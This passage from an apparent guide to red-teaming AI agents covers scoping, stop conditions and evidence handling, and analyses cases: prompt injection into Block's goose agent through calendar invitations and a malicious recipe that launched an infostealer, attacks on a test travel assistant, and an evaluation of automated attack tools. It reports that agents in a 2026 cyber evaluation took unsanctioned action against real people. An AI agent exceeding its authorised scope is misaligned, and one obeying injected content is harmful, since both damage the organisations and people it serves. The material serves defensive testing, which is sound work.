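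Most companies would do best to test both a copy and the live system, starting with the copy. Testers can carry out complete attacks on the copy and compare its settings with the live ones. They can then use the live system only for what they cannot test on the copy, such as whether a busy approver would stop an improper payment request. As a compromise, Google's red team attacks the company's systems but creates synthetic accounts as targets, and takes steps to ensure that it never touches real customer data. Financial firms that supervisors select for testing under DORA must test live systems.

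### What should the testers and defenders know?

In a black-box test, the testers receive no inside information about the system. In a white-box test, they receive its design and specifications, and in a grey-box test, they receive only part of that information. The Japan AI Safety Institute considers black-box testing closest to a real attacker's position, while white-box testing can check more of the defences.

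A black-box test of the procurement agent would show how much an outsider could work out, and would avoid findings that depend on information no outsider could have. However, testers with three weeks might spend two of them discovering which tools the agent has, while a real attacker can take months or ask a former employee.

It is therefore usually better to give the testers full information, provided that the report states what the attacker needed to know for each attack. The finance director can then distinguish attacks that any supplier could carry out from those that only an insider could. Companies that use a commercial model can normally test it only as a black box, so full information may not be available for every component. The institute expects most engagements to mix the methods.

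Deciding whether to tell the defenders is harder. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends giving the affected teams the content, schedule and likely impact of the test. Where necessary, testers can also ask for changes to monitoring, such as suppressing alerts. These steps prevent test alerts from hiding a real attack and staff from shutting down the finance system over an exercise. But the institute also wants the report to state whether the system's operators detected the successful attacks, and testers cannot find this out if the alerts are turned off.

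Fabian and Rosenblatt describe Google's use of a detailed activity log that helps defenders tell the red team's actions from a real attack, which makes it easier to leave the alerts on during a test. After the exercise, both sides use the log to compare what happened with what the defenders noticed. A company could tell only a few senior people about the test and make sure that one of them can check the log at any hour. Secrecy is less useful when the testers are working on a copy of the system that nobody monitors, so in that case the company may as well tell everyone.

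### Limits and stop conditions

Google limits its tests to systems, services and devices that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. Testers may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. A smaller company probably rents its email and finance software, so copying the ownership rule would exclude much of its pipeline from testing. It would need the vendors' permission to test that software.

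The team must also agree how far to take each attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute offers three levels: showing that an attack is possible, gathering evidence that it would probably work, and confirming that it does work. Testers may decide for ethical, legal or social reasons not to run a scenario, but they should still report it if the risk is high. For example, managers would then know about a serious payment risk even if nobody had tried to make the payment.

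Before the test starts, the institute wants agreement on the expected damage, the criteria for continuing or stopping, the recovery procedures, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. The team should also be ready for a real attack during the exercise. In a 2024 version of its bounty rules for Copilot, Microsoft told researchers to stop and contact the company if they found customer data or were unsure whether it was safe to continue.

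Testers of the procurement agent could stop the test if they see a real supplier's data, if an action reaches a system outside the scope, or if nobody can tell whether an alert comes from the test. Someone with the authority to disable the test accounts should be reachable whenever the test is running.

### A scope sheet for the procurement agent

The company and job titles in this example are invented, but its elements come from published guidance. OWASP recommends clear ownership, and the Japan AI Safety Institute covers permission, test environments and evidence. The forbidden actions are based on Google's and Microsoft's rules and the institute's advice on protecting live services.

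| Part of the pipeline | Owner | Permission | Test environment | Forbidden actions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tools:** create payments, edit contracts, send email | Head of accounts payable | Finance director's written approval | Copy of the finance system and contract repository, with no link to the bank | Making a real payment, changing a real contract or emailing anyone outside the test | Tool-call logs, and payment and contract records from before and after |
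| **Connectors:** mailbox, contract repository, finance system | IT integration manager | IT director's approval and each vendor's terms or written consent | Test accounts with each vendor | Attacking vendors' infrastructure, overloading a service or reaching other customers' data | Connector logs, including those requested from vendors |
| **Data sources:** supplier emails, invoices, contracts, agent memory | Head of procurement | Procurement director's approval | Invented suppliers and documents, with a separate memory store | Opening real suppliers' data or leaving test content behind | List of test items, record of what the agent read, and proof of removal |
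| **Identities:** agent's account, employees' delegated tokens | Identity manager | Security director's approval | Temporary accounts with the same permissions as the live ones | Using a real employee's login or keeping access after the test | Login and permission logs, and confirmation that the accounts are closed |

The sheet should also list the dates, attacker roles, harmful outcomes, emergency contacts and stop conditions. It should record the versions of the model, system instructions and tools, because the results may not apply once any of these changes.

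Filling in the sheet can expose problems before the test. For example, if the contract repository's vendor has not consented, the permission box for that connector will be empty. The company can then wait for consent, leave the vendor's servers out of the test, or test only its own settings.

This sheet excludes the live finance system, so a company that also wants to test its real approvers would need a second sheet for a limited live test.

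### Running the test and preserving evidence

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends attacking in three stages. Testers first try a broad range of known attacks on the model, then adapt the successful ones to the organisation's scenarios, and finally run them against the whole system to see whether they cause real harm. OWASP's earlier *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) moves similarly from the model to its implementation, then to the surrounding system, and then to its use by people and agents.

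This order is efficient because testers can reuse an attack in several scenarios, but when the target is an agent, a team that runs out of time will have tested the model thoroughly and the finance system barely at all. If the engagement is short, testers should therefore reserve most of the time for the final stage.

The institute also expects testers to change or add scenarios when they find an unexpected weakness, and it calls for experienced people to do this. Any new scenario must still stay within the scope. If testers discover that the procurement agent can reach the payroll system, they should report the connection and ask the owner's permission before going further.

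Snyk says testers should document every action, error and unexpected response as it happens. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends keeping all the logs that automated tools can produce, recording the inputs in manual tests, and taking screenshots of successful attacks and their effects. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise running agents where they cannot write to the logs. Testers also need a record of the agent's context, because payment and login records don't show which document misled it.

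The evidence is sensitive because it may contain working attacks and confidential data. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants organisations to protect it and keep it for a set period. When the attacks end, testers should save the evidence before any clean-up, since resetting a test environment could erase it. The temporary accounts must then be removed and any relaxed defences returned to their normal settings.

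### Containing the testing tools

Testing tools can put an organisation at risk. They may hold credentials for the target, store details of its weaknesses and send attacks without a person approving each one. If the tool is an agent, it may also misunderstand the scope or read hostile content from the system it is testing.

Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, examined 12 open-source security-testing agents and found that a hostile target could take over the tester's computer through 10 of them. They advise building these tools on the assumption that the model may behave maliciously, and limiting the damage it can do.

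An agent can also exceed its task when no attacker is involved. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, agents in a July 2026 cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. It now requires a specific reason for giving an evaluation internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

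To contain the testing tool in the procurement test, the team would run it on an isolated machine that can reach only the systems on the scope sheet. It would have temporary credentials with no access to live payments, and a person outside its control would watch its activity and be able to stop it. Written instructions to stay within scope are still worth including, but the network and account restrictions should hold even if the tool ignores the instructions.

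These restrictions can make a test less realistic. If a tool has no internet access, testers cannot find out what an attacker might achieve by combining the company's systems with outside services. If that matters, the company can allow the connections the scenario needs, with permission from whoever runs the services.

### Reporting and fixing

The testers should report an urgent weakness immediately. For every successful attack, the Japan AI Safety Institute wants the full report to explain the preconditions, the route in, the evidence of success, the likely damage and possible remedies. It should also list the scenarios and state whether the system's operators detected the attacks. The manager responsible for the agent then adds the business impact and writes a final report for senior management.

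The manager knows the business well but may have a reason to play down the findings. The company could avoid this problem by also giving senior management the testers' original report.

A failure is often easier to identify than its cause. If the procurement agent made a fraudulent test payment, the model might have followed an instruction in an invoice, the account might have had no payment limit, and the approver might not have checked the supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method for tracing an incident to weaknesses in the whole system, which can help investigators avoid blaming only the last component that failed.

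The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends emergency, temporary and fundamental fixes. For the procurement agent, the emergency fix might be to withdraw its ability to pay. A temporary fix could restore that ability but require a second person to approve each payment. A fundamental fix could be to make the finance system reject any supplier or amount that an authorised employee has not already approved.

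Blocking only the exact message the testers used would be easier and would stop the original attack in a retest, but a reworded attack might still succeed. The institute says that filters and other model defences cannot guarantee protection, and recommends using several together and adjusting them over time.

OWASP's manual, as NeuralTrust describes it, pairs every confirmed attack with a way for defenders to detect it. It also turns successful attacks into regression tests, which developers rerun after changes to check that old weaknesses have not returned.

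### When to test again

The company needs to check that its fixes work. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests checking the configuration, reviewing documents or repeating the red-team exercise if necessary. The right method depends on the fix. If the company has removed the agent's permission to edit contracts, a tester can confirm this by trying to edit one with the agent's account. If it has rewritten the system instructions to make the agent more cautious with invoices, only another set of attacks can show whether the agent behaves differently.

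Later changes can also make the results outdated. NHI Mgmt Group recommends testing after changes to prompts, models, tools, memory sources or permissions. It based this advice on a blog post by Lasso Security, a vendor, but independent guidance supports much of it. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists model updates, new system instructions, changes to defences, new threats, unexpected problems and shifts in the system's environment as reasons to test again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want evaluations to cover changes in models, tools and access.

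The guides say little about how much testing to repeat after each change. For the procurement agent, a reasonable minimum might be:

| Trigger | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or system instructions | The vendor replaces the model | Earlier successful attacks and the most harmful scenarios |
| New tool or connector | The agent gains a tool for adding suppliers | Every attack route that could use it, including combinations with payment |
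| New data source or memory | The agent starts keeping notes between tasks | Attacks through that content, including delayed effects |
| Wider permissions | The payment limit rises | The account's limits and the approval process |
| Changed defences | The company replaces its email filter | Attacks the old filter blocked, and whether legitimate invoices still get through |
| New threat or incident | Another company reports an attack on a similar agent | The affected route, then any others with the same weakness |

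Model upgrades are the hardest case because they can be frequent, and a vendor may control when they happen. NHI Mgmt Group recommends continuous testing tied to the version in use. The large differences between models in CAISI's competition support this, since a new model may be vulnerable to an attack that its predecessor resisted. A red-team report from March could therefore be a poor guide to an agent that received a new model in April.

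But a full engagement after every upgrade would be expensive, and some findings would not change. An agent's account that can pay any supplier without approval can still do so after the vendor replaces the model. The testers can confirm that permission in minutes and spend the rest of their time on attacks that depend on the model's decisions.

Automatically repeating the earlier attacks is a reasonable compromise, but the new model may resist all of them and still be vulnerable to attacks that weren't included. Companies therefore also need people to look for new attacks periodically, especially against agents that can move money or disclose confidential data.

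The company can introduce an upgrade to some tasks before others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend introducing agents in stages, gradually increasing their access and autonomy, and keeping the ability to return to an earlier version. The company could let the upgraded procurement agent prepare payments but not send them until the new tests are complete. If the vendor offers no way to delay an upgrade or go back to the old model, the company can still prevent the agent from sending payments by restricting its account.

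## What have red teams found in real company agents?

Block, the financial technology company that owns Square and Cash App, has given one of the most detailed public accounts of a company attacking its own agent. Its red team tried to break into employees' laptops through goose, an open-source agent that Block developed and its staff use for coding and other work. Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes two campaigns that failed and a third that succeeded.

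### Operation Pale Fire

The exercise, called Operation Pale Fire, started from the question "In what ways could attackers leverage goose to compromise Block employees?" The testers wanted to run their own software on an employee's laptop. To test Block's defences against a realistic threat, they asked its threat intelligence team which attacks it was seeing, and built an imitation of a common infostealer, a type of malware that collects passwords and other data.

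Block published its account on 15 January 2026 but did not date the exercise. ZenML's *Red Teaming an Internal AI Agent Through Prompt Injection and Social Engineering*, a summary of a talk by the team, dates it to autumn 2024. But the summary also describes employees using Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so at least part of the exercise probably took place in 2025. Details that appear only in ZenML's summary need some caution.

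The testers first surveyed the connectors that employees commonly used with goose, looking for any that brought in content from outsiders. They chose Google Calendar. Employees used this connector to ask goose about their day, and anyone outside Block could put an invitation on an employee's calendar. Goose also came with a tool for running commands on the employee's laptop, which an outsider might be able to trigger through a calendar invitation.

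In the first campaign, the testers sent employees calendar invitations containing instructions for goose, then waited for someone to ask it about the day's meetings. Google limited them to about 50 invitations a day. They had not hit this limit in their trials because it doesn't apply to invitations within an organisation. After about five days, the attack had not worked on anyone.

Several things weakened the calendar attack. Block lets employees choose from many models, and an attack that worked on one could fail on another, even from the same vendor. According to ZenML, the testers had prepared their attack for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and it had little effect on employees using Sonnet 3.7 or GPT-4. They had also practised on calendars with two or three entries, whereas employees typically had eight to ten, so the malicious entry had less influence. After an update during the campaign, the calendar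 connector often fetched the wrong dates and missed the invitation. This bug protected Block by accident, and a later fix could have made the attack possible again.

The second campaign used "recipes", which are reusable workflows that goose users can share and that combine instructions, settings and connectors. The text of a recipe became part of goose's system instructions, so it had more influence over the model than a calendar entry did. Users also could not easily see what a recipe contained before they ran it.

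The testers invited employees to a video meeting, ran it like an internal training session and persuaded attendees to try a malicious recipe. Their server recorded several requests, which showed the deception had worked, but the imitation malware never ran because the testers had made a typo. ZenML reports that goose had corrected the typo during rehearsals, so nobody had noticed it.

In the third campaign, the testers contacted goose's developers through public channels, pretending to have found a bug in recipes. An employee ran the recipe to investigate, which started the infostealer on their laptop. Open-source developers have to look into bug reports from strangers, so a safer way to open unfamiliar recipes would have been a better defence than telling them to distrust unfamiliar senders.

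### Detection and repairs

Block's monitoring flagged suspicious activity shortly after the third campaign began. Its detection and response team isolated the affected environment and worked with the red team to trace what had happened. According to ZenML's summary, the infostealer's behaviour triggered the alert, and the defenders then confirmed through an agreed procedure that the malware belonged to the red team.

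This was a good result for Block's existing defences against malware. It is weaker evidence that Block would notice a hijacked agent, since an attacker could have used goose for something less conspicuous, such as reading a confidential document that the employee was allowed to open. Block concluded that it needed to see more of how agents interact with the computers they run on. It describes its response as quick but gives no times, so other companies can't compare theirs.

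Block made changes in three areas:

- **Calendar policy:** Invitations from unknown outsiders no longer appear on an employee's main calendar until the employee has acknowledged them.
- **The agent:** Goose now shows a recipe's instructions when a user loads it and filters the text. Block has also added a first version of a prompt-injection detector.
- **Monitoring:** Defenders can better connect an agent's actions with events on the computer, and their response procedures include steps for investigating AI.

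ZenML adds that the open-source injection detectors Block tried raised too many false alarms, so it built its own. Block also restricted the commands goose could run, because not every user needs all of them, and reviewed the connectors in its internal marketplace. A Google Docs connector could share documents with people outside the company.

Most of these changes are to the software and policies around the model. Block does not report repeating the three campaigns afterwards, so its account is better evidence that the weaknesses existed than that the changes fixed them.

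### What a test of the model would have missed

Operation Pale Fire shows how testing only the model could have misled Block. If Block had tested only Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a malicious calendar entry, it would probably have overestimated the danger of that route, which produced nothing in five days of real attempts. It would also have missed the recipes, because they are a feature of goose, not of any model.

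Testing every model on Block's list would have shown how the models differed, but not which ones employees were using, how full employees' calendars were or what the connector update had changed. It also could not have shown whether employees would join a stranger's meeting, a developer would run a stranger's recipe, or the response team would notice the malware.

Model tests would still have helped the red team prepare. ZenML reports that the testers had assumed prompt injection would be easier than it was, and regretted not building an automated way to measure how well their attack worked across models and versions. Without those measurements, they could not tell how much of the first campaign's failure was due to the models and how much to the calendars, the connector or chance.

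### Milliman's travel assistant

*Securing AI agents* (Milliman, 2026) describes a narrower exercise. Milliman, an actuarial and consulting firm, built a fictional travel assistant for holidays in Cornwall, and the security company DeepKeep attacked it. The agent checked each request against a list of permitted topics, then passed it to a supervising component that called tools for weather, hotels and bookings. The agent had no real customers, and Milliman describes no security team whose response DeepKeep could test.

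DeepKeep tested the assistant only through its public endpoint, without seeing the code. It ran many attacks with an automated agent, while its researchers carried out longer conversations by hand. They tested whether the assistant would stay on the subject of Cornwall, follow its own rules and keep internal information private.

They reported nine findings. The assistant revealed a database query and the internal services it had used, disclosed what appeared to be another person's booking, and invented a story about conflict between residents and tourists. It also inserted fake records, changed the structure of its database, and made so many tool calls that an outside service stopped accepting them. Finally, it wrote code on request, checked the weather outside its permitted area, and confirmed a free night's stay that nobody had authorised.

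These findings differ greatly in seriousness, and Milliman doesn't rank them or give the share of attempts that succeeded. Two overlap, since both involve adding a column to a database table. Others depend on what the assistant told the testers. Milliman labels the free night "financial loss", but its description shows only that the assistant confirmed the offer, not that the booking system recorded it. The other person's booking may also have been invented, as Milliman calls its owner a "supposed third party". The published paper omits the detailed traces in the full red-team report, which might settle these points.

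The nine findings in Milliman's table cover only six of OWASP's ten risks for agents, although its summary describes weaknesses across "virtually the entire OWASP taxonomy". The four missing risks are abuse of identities and privileges, compromised suppliers, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. A tester with access only to a public endpoint would struggle to examine most of these, so their absence from the findings is weak evidence that the assistant was secure against them.

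The instructions given to testers also affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that changing the type of harm testers were told to look for altered the results about as much as changing the target model. DeepKeep's three aims were sensible for a travel assistant, but a team told to steal the agent's credentials might have reported very different findings.

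In its own testing of a data source, Milliman found that a hotel owner who could edit their own database entry could make the assistant tell later customers that rival hotels were closed. The customer's question was harmless, so a filter on customer messages would not have caught the attack.

Milliman then tested DeepKeep's firewall at that point, the user's input. The firewall blocked 94% of attacks and wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate requests. Milliman doesn't say how many attacks it used or how it chose them, so the 94% is hard to interpret. DeepKeep also had a commercial interest in the results, since it both found the weaknesses and supplied the product meant to address them. Milliman recommends further controls on tool calls and outputs but reports no test of them.

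### McKinsey's Lilli platform

In the McKinsey case, an AI agent used an ordinary web flaw to get into Lilli, the consulting firm's internal platform for chatting with AI and searching its research. On 28 February 2026, the agent, built by the security start-up CodeWall, found that 22 of the platform's web interfaces did not require a login. One of them was vulnerable to SQL injection, the old database attack that David C compares with prompt injection, so the agent did not need to manipulate Lilli's model.

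CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* claims that within two hours the agent could read and change the whole production database. CodeWall reported the flaw to McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the exposed interfaces the next day. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the flaw and says the firm fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data.

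CodeWall's figures have changed as others repeated them. The table compares the original figures with later statements, including those in the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* and DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026).

| CodeWall's figure | Later statements |
|---|---|
| 46.5 million chat messages | Milliman says the agent pulled them out; CodeWall describes them as accessible |
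| 728,000 files | The Financial Times describes a list of file names, and a person close to McKinsey told it the files were stored separately and "never at risk" |
| 57,000 user accounts | Milliman calls these users' "credentials", which CodeWall did not claim |
| 95 configurations, including system instructions and model settings | Milliman and DHInsights describe all 95 as system prompts |

In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian criticises CodeWall for failing to distinguish between what its agent could reach, what it accessed and what it took. CodeWall's large figures, such as the millions of messages, probably describe what the database held. CodeWall says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaws and their extent, and it published no evidence that it had copied the millions of messages.

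It did see some real data, including an employee identifier and individual employees' search histories. This doesn't necessarily contradict McKinsey's statement, which covers client data and doesn't mention employees' data. CodeWall also describes the 57,000 accounts as "every employee on the platform", but puts the workforce at just over 43,000. Accounts of former staff could explain the difference, though CodeWall doesn't say so.

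The possible damage was greater because the same database held the instructions that govern Lilli's answers. CodeWall says an attacker could have changed them to alter the advice Lilli gave consultants across the firm, but it does not report changing any itself. It also claims that such a change would leave no trace in the logs, but Kiledjian points out that this depends on how the company monitors its database.

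*McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, by Promptfoo co-founder D'Angelo, treats the case as a conventional software failure that affected an AI system. Promptfoo makes tools for testing AI. A thorough conventional penetration test could have found the flaw, but a test of Lilli's model would have missed it. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years. McKinsey did not comment on those tests in its statement.

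It is also unclear whether this was an authorised test. Price told The Stack that CodeWall considered McKinsey's disclosure policy explicit permission. He said CodeWall asked for legal protection when it reported the flaw, and that McKinsey later corrected a draft of the article and agreed its publication date, but this cooperation came after the attack. DHInsights reports that the attack fell under McKinsey's disclosure programme on HackerOne, which covers designated systems, but does not show that Lilli was one of them. Kiledjian found no confirmation of this either.

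Block's testers had their employer's permission and an agreed way to identify themselves to the defenders. CodeWall describes no such arrangement with McKinsey, and nobody set out to measure how McKinsey's security team would respond. McKinsey says a researcher alerted it to the flaw, which doesn't establish whether its own monitoring had detected anything.

### Publication bias

Block, DeepKeep and CodeWall all found serious weaknesses, but this doesn't mean that most company agents have them. Organisations choose which exercises to publish. A company has good reason not to disclose a flaw it hasn't fixed, and an exercise that finds nothing is less interesting to write about. If Block's team had stopped after its first five days, it would have had a useful negative result but might never have published it.

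Security vendors have a further reason to publish successful attacks, because these accounts can help sell their products. CodeWall ends its article by inviting organisations to try its testing platform, and Milliman's paper presents DeepKeep's firewall as part of the solution. Block had less to sell, but a detailed account of problems found and fixed can still reassure goose users.

Researchers who study AI incidents have the same difficulty. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that problems found in development and testing may go unreported partly because companies have no incentive or duty to disclose them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that incident data usually reflect reporting habits more than how often incidents occur.

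Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely organisations use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. If twice as many companies published successful attacks on their agents next year, the agents might be less secure, but there might also be more agents in use or more companies willing to disclose attacks.

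Repeated coverage can also make one case look like several. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Lilli attack, *Incident 1412*, is based only on CodeWall's own report. Milliman and DHInsights drew on the same claims. McKinsey separately confirmed the flaw, but not CodeWall's figures.

A published case can still prove that a particular failure is possible. Operation Pale Fire shows that a shared workflow could lead to malware on an employee's laptop, so a company whose agent accepts outside workflows and can run commands has good reason to test that route. The case doesn't show how likely the attack is to work at that company.

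NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the company's AI red team on "multiple" agents. The agents the team could exploit typically had the same problems: poor control over who could use the agent, tools that could run arbitrary code, unrestricted outbound connections, and exposed passwords or keys. Some agents held one employee's credentials but would respond to any authorised user on the internal network.

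NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or how many it exploited. Four failures in five agents would be much more worrying than four in fifty. Those two numbers would give readers a failure rate, though only for the agents NVIDIA chose to test.

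## How much of a pipeline can automated testing tools cover?

DeepKeep ran many of its attacks on Milliman's travel assistant with an automated agent, and CodeWall had software search for a way into Lilli. Automated red-teaming services do this kind of work for other companies. They generate attacks, deliver them to an AI system and score the results. Current services are fairly good at attacking an agent through conversation, but much weaker at attacking it through the documents and web pages it reads. They also reveal little about what the agent's accounts can do.

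### How a service works

A test starts with an objective, such as getting the procurement agent to pay an unapproved supplier. An attack generator, usually a language model, writes messages to achieve it. A delivery route carries each message to the agent, and a scorer decides whether the attack worked. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), a guide from a security consultancy, describes the simplest arrangement, in which one model writes the attack, the target answers, and another model judges whether the target passed.

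Promptfoo's *Architecture*, part of the documentation for an open-source tool, describes a feedback loop. The tool's plugins write attacks for particular weaknesses, such as leaks of personal data, and its strategies vary how it delivers them, from re-encoding one message to holding a long conversation. When an attack fails, the tool uses the reply to write a follow-up, and it continues until it finds a weakness or reaches its limit on attempts. A clean result therefore depends partly on that limit, and a report of one weakness doesn't show how many other attacks would work.

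The delivery route determines which parts of a pipeline the test can reach. Promptfoo supports more than 30 types of target, including web interfaces and browsers, so a team could easily point it at the procurement agent's chat window. A test with a malicious invoice takes more work, because somebody has to connect the generator to the mailbox, start the agent's normal task once the invoice has arrived, and then collect the evidence.

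Many scorers are language models that read only the agent's reply, which may not match what happened in the finance system. Checking logs or the system's state is more reliable, but testers usually have to build that check themselves.

### GreyZone: four services, ten applications

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the National University of Singapore, provides the best evidence on how well these services work. It tested the services instead of the agents and checked every outcome independently. The services were Promptfoo, Dreadnode, Microsoft's PyRIT and Confident AI's DeepTeam.

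OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo to build into its agent platform, and OpenAI's *Red teaming* documentation describes a managed testing service for enterprise customers. A company whose agent runs on an OpenAI model could therefore end up testing it with OpenAI's software. Nothing suggests that this has biased any results, but it makes tests by outsiders more valuable.

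Zhou and colleagues ran ten open-source agent applications built by other developers on their own server. They replaced some outside services with stand-ins, such as a simulated trading system and a Gmail emulator. Each of the 46 scenarios consists of a rule that the application should uphold, an objective that would break it, and a list of what the attacker may access. In one scenario, a seller who can post a product review tries to make a shopping agent email them a customer's order details. A program then searches the outgoing mail for real customer data, ignoring both the agent's reply and the service's own score.

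Each service attempted each scenario three times, for a total of 552 runs. The researchers restored the application to a clean state before every attempt. Services could send up to ten messages in a direct attack but plant only one piece of content in an indirect one.

PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs (25.4%), and DeepTeam succeeded in 29 (21.0%). These counts include partial successes, such as leaking one of three protected facts. PyRIT earned full credit in 29 of its successful runs, Dreadnode in 27 and Promptfoo in 25. Dreadnode's total score ranged from 8.5 to 12.5 out of 46 across repetitions, so these results don't justify ranking the top three.

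The table combines the results of all four services, which together covered 18 of the 46 scenarios. A scenario counts as covered if at least one service succeeded in it at least once.

| Application | How the attack arrives | Scenarios | Covered | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox Zero (email) | Emails | 3 | 3 | 24 of 36 |
| Clawith (office assistant) | Group chat | 5 | 4 | 35 of 60 |
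| Commonly (team collaboration) | Group messages | 6 | 4 | 42 of 72 |
| ZerePy (social media and crypto payments) | Posts and replies | 4 | 4 | 11 of 48 |
| Letta Code (programming) | Issue threads | 3 | 1 | 6 of 36 |
| Shopware (online shop) | Reviews, listings, invoices, notes | 5 | 1 | 12 of 60 |
| Alpaca (share trading) | News, posts, listings | 6 | 1 | 4 of 72 |
| Banking Assistant | Chat, invoice fields | 2 | 0 | 0 of 24 |
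| Smart Home | Camera feed, web pages, device data | 6 | 0 | 0 of 72 |
| kubectl-ai (server management) | Event messages, logs, tool output | 6 | 0 | 0 of 72 |

The attacker's route to the agent made a large difference. In 24 scenarios, the attacker could only plant content for the agent to find while working, such as a product review, a news post, an invoice note or a log entry. The services covered two of these scenarios and succeeded in 16 of 288 runs, or 6%. In the other 22, the attacker could write chat messages, issue comments, emails or social-media posts. The services covered 16 of these and succeeded in 118 of 264 runs, or 45%. Zhou and colleagues don't report this split, but it follows from the routes and results they list.

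Some of that gap probably comes from the test rules, which let a service adapt to the agent's replies over ten messages but allowed only one attempt when it had to plant an item. A criminal wouldn't be bound by that limit and could send a second invoice. Even so, the procurement agent is most exposed through documents from outsiders, and that route resembles the ones on which the services did worst.

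Running all four services helped only a little, covering 18 scenarios compared with 15 for PyRIT or Dreadnode alone. Four scenarios succeeded with only one service, and in just one run each, so another service might also have found them with a few more runs. Seven scenarios succeeded in all 12 runs, and a company with similar weaknesses would probably find them with any of the four services.

The runs were also quick and cheap. They took 68 to 133 seconds on average, depending on the service, and Zhou and colleagues put the cost of PyRIT's recorded tokens at about half a cent to two cents a run. Those figures exclude the work of connecting each service, preparing each application and writing 46 outcome checks, which would probably be most of a company's cost.

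The 25% figure isn't a reliable estimate for another company's agent. Eight of the applications ran on GPT-4.1 mini and the other two, Alpaca and Shopware, on Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models from 2025. A newer model might resist more of these attacks. However, the researchers chose GPT models to write the services' attacks because some newer models might refuse, and a better attacker might have succeeded more often. Three repetitions are also too few to distinguish an attack that rarely succeeds from one that never does.

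### Strong agent or weak tool?

The four services made 168 attempts on Banking Assistant, Smart Home and kubectl-ai, and none succeeded. The model alone can't explain this, because all three applications ran on GPT-4.1 mini and attacks succeeded 118 times against other applications with the same model. Permissions or system instructions may have stopped the attempts, or the services may have written weak attacks, so a buyer can't conclude from this result that the three applications are secure.

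The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 raise the same doubt. Attacks succeeded in 12% of runs on the two GreyZone applications that used it, but in 80% of scenarios in AgentRedBench, where the attacker could revise its message up to four times. StackOne had picked those scenarios because Haiku was vulnerable in them, which partly explains the difference. Still, anyone who had seen only the 12% figure would have trusted the model too much.

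One of the failed attacks in Banking Assistant resembles the procurement example. An outsider adds a note to an invoice, and a user then asks the assistant to pay the invoice. In a run that Zhou and colleagues traced, the assistant selected the attacker as the payee and asked the user to confirm the payment. The test allowed no further messages from the user, so the payment was never confirmed, no money moved, and the attack counted as a failure.

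The agent had not resisted this attack. The confirmation step was the only safeguard left, and it would work only if a busy employee noticed the wrong name. The tool also had a weakness. Promptfoo's instructions mentioned the confirmation step, but the note it wrote did not account for it. A company that recorded only "no payment made" would miss both problems.

Automated tools can also miss a vulnerability by chance. In one Clawith scenario, an ordinary employee tries to use a shared assistant to get a confidential negotiation memo from a private agent. Promptfoo failed in all three scored runs but succeeded in what must have been a separate run, which the researchers describe as a case study. The assistant accepted the employee's unverified claim to have permission, requested the memo without saying who wanted it, and posted the figures to the group. A company that relied on the three scored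 runs would have missed this confused deputy problem, which involved both agents.

Zhou and colleagues treat a negative result as showing only that the service did not demonstrate the attack under the tested conditions. They also excluded ten invalid or incomplete attempts from the count, because an attack that never reaches the agent doesn't test its defences.

A company can reduce the uncertainty by first running the tool on a copy of its agent with a known weakness, for example a procurement agent whose payment limit the testers have removed. If the tool misses that weakness, a clean result on the real agent is very weak evidence of security. The testers should also read the logs of some failed attacks to see how far the attacks got.

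### What PyRIT can and cannot observe

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) looks at one of the four tools in more detail. The Alliance and the OWASP AI Exchange compared PyRIT with the requirements in the Alliance's red-teaming guide. They set it up to target GPT-4 and Azure OpenAI services, so the study is mainly about what the tool can do and much less about how it performs against a working agent.

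| Task | Support in PyRIT |
|---|---|
| Sending prompts in bulk, long conversations, rewording attacks, scoring replies, keeping logs | Full |
| Role escalation, memory poisoning, changing the agent's goal | Yes, with custom prompts, but judged from replies |
| Tool misuse | Partial: the model's statements about tools, not its actual tool calls |
| Behaviour over long tasks | Partial: long conversations, but no built-in detection of gradual change |
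| Tracking the agent's internal state | None |
| Coordination between several agents | None |

The second row covers less than it seems to, because PyRIT does not control an agent's real permissions. A role-escalation test only tells the model that it has a new role and reads its reply. If the procurement agent's model accepted the new role, that would be worth knowing, but the finance system would still apply the old payment limit. PyRIT also doesn't test for network intrusion or ways around a login, so it would not have found the stolen Drift tokens or the open interfaces in Lilli.

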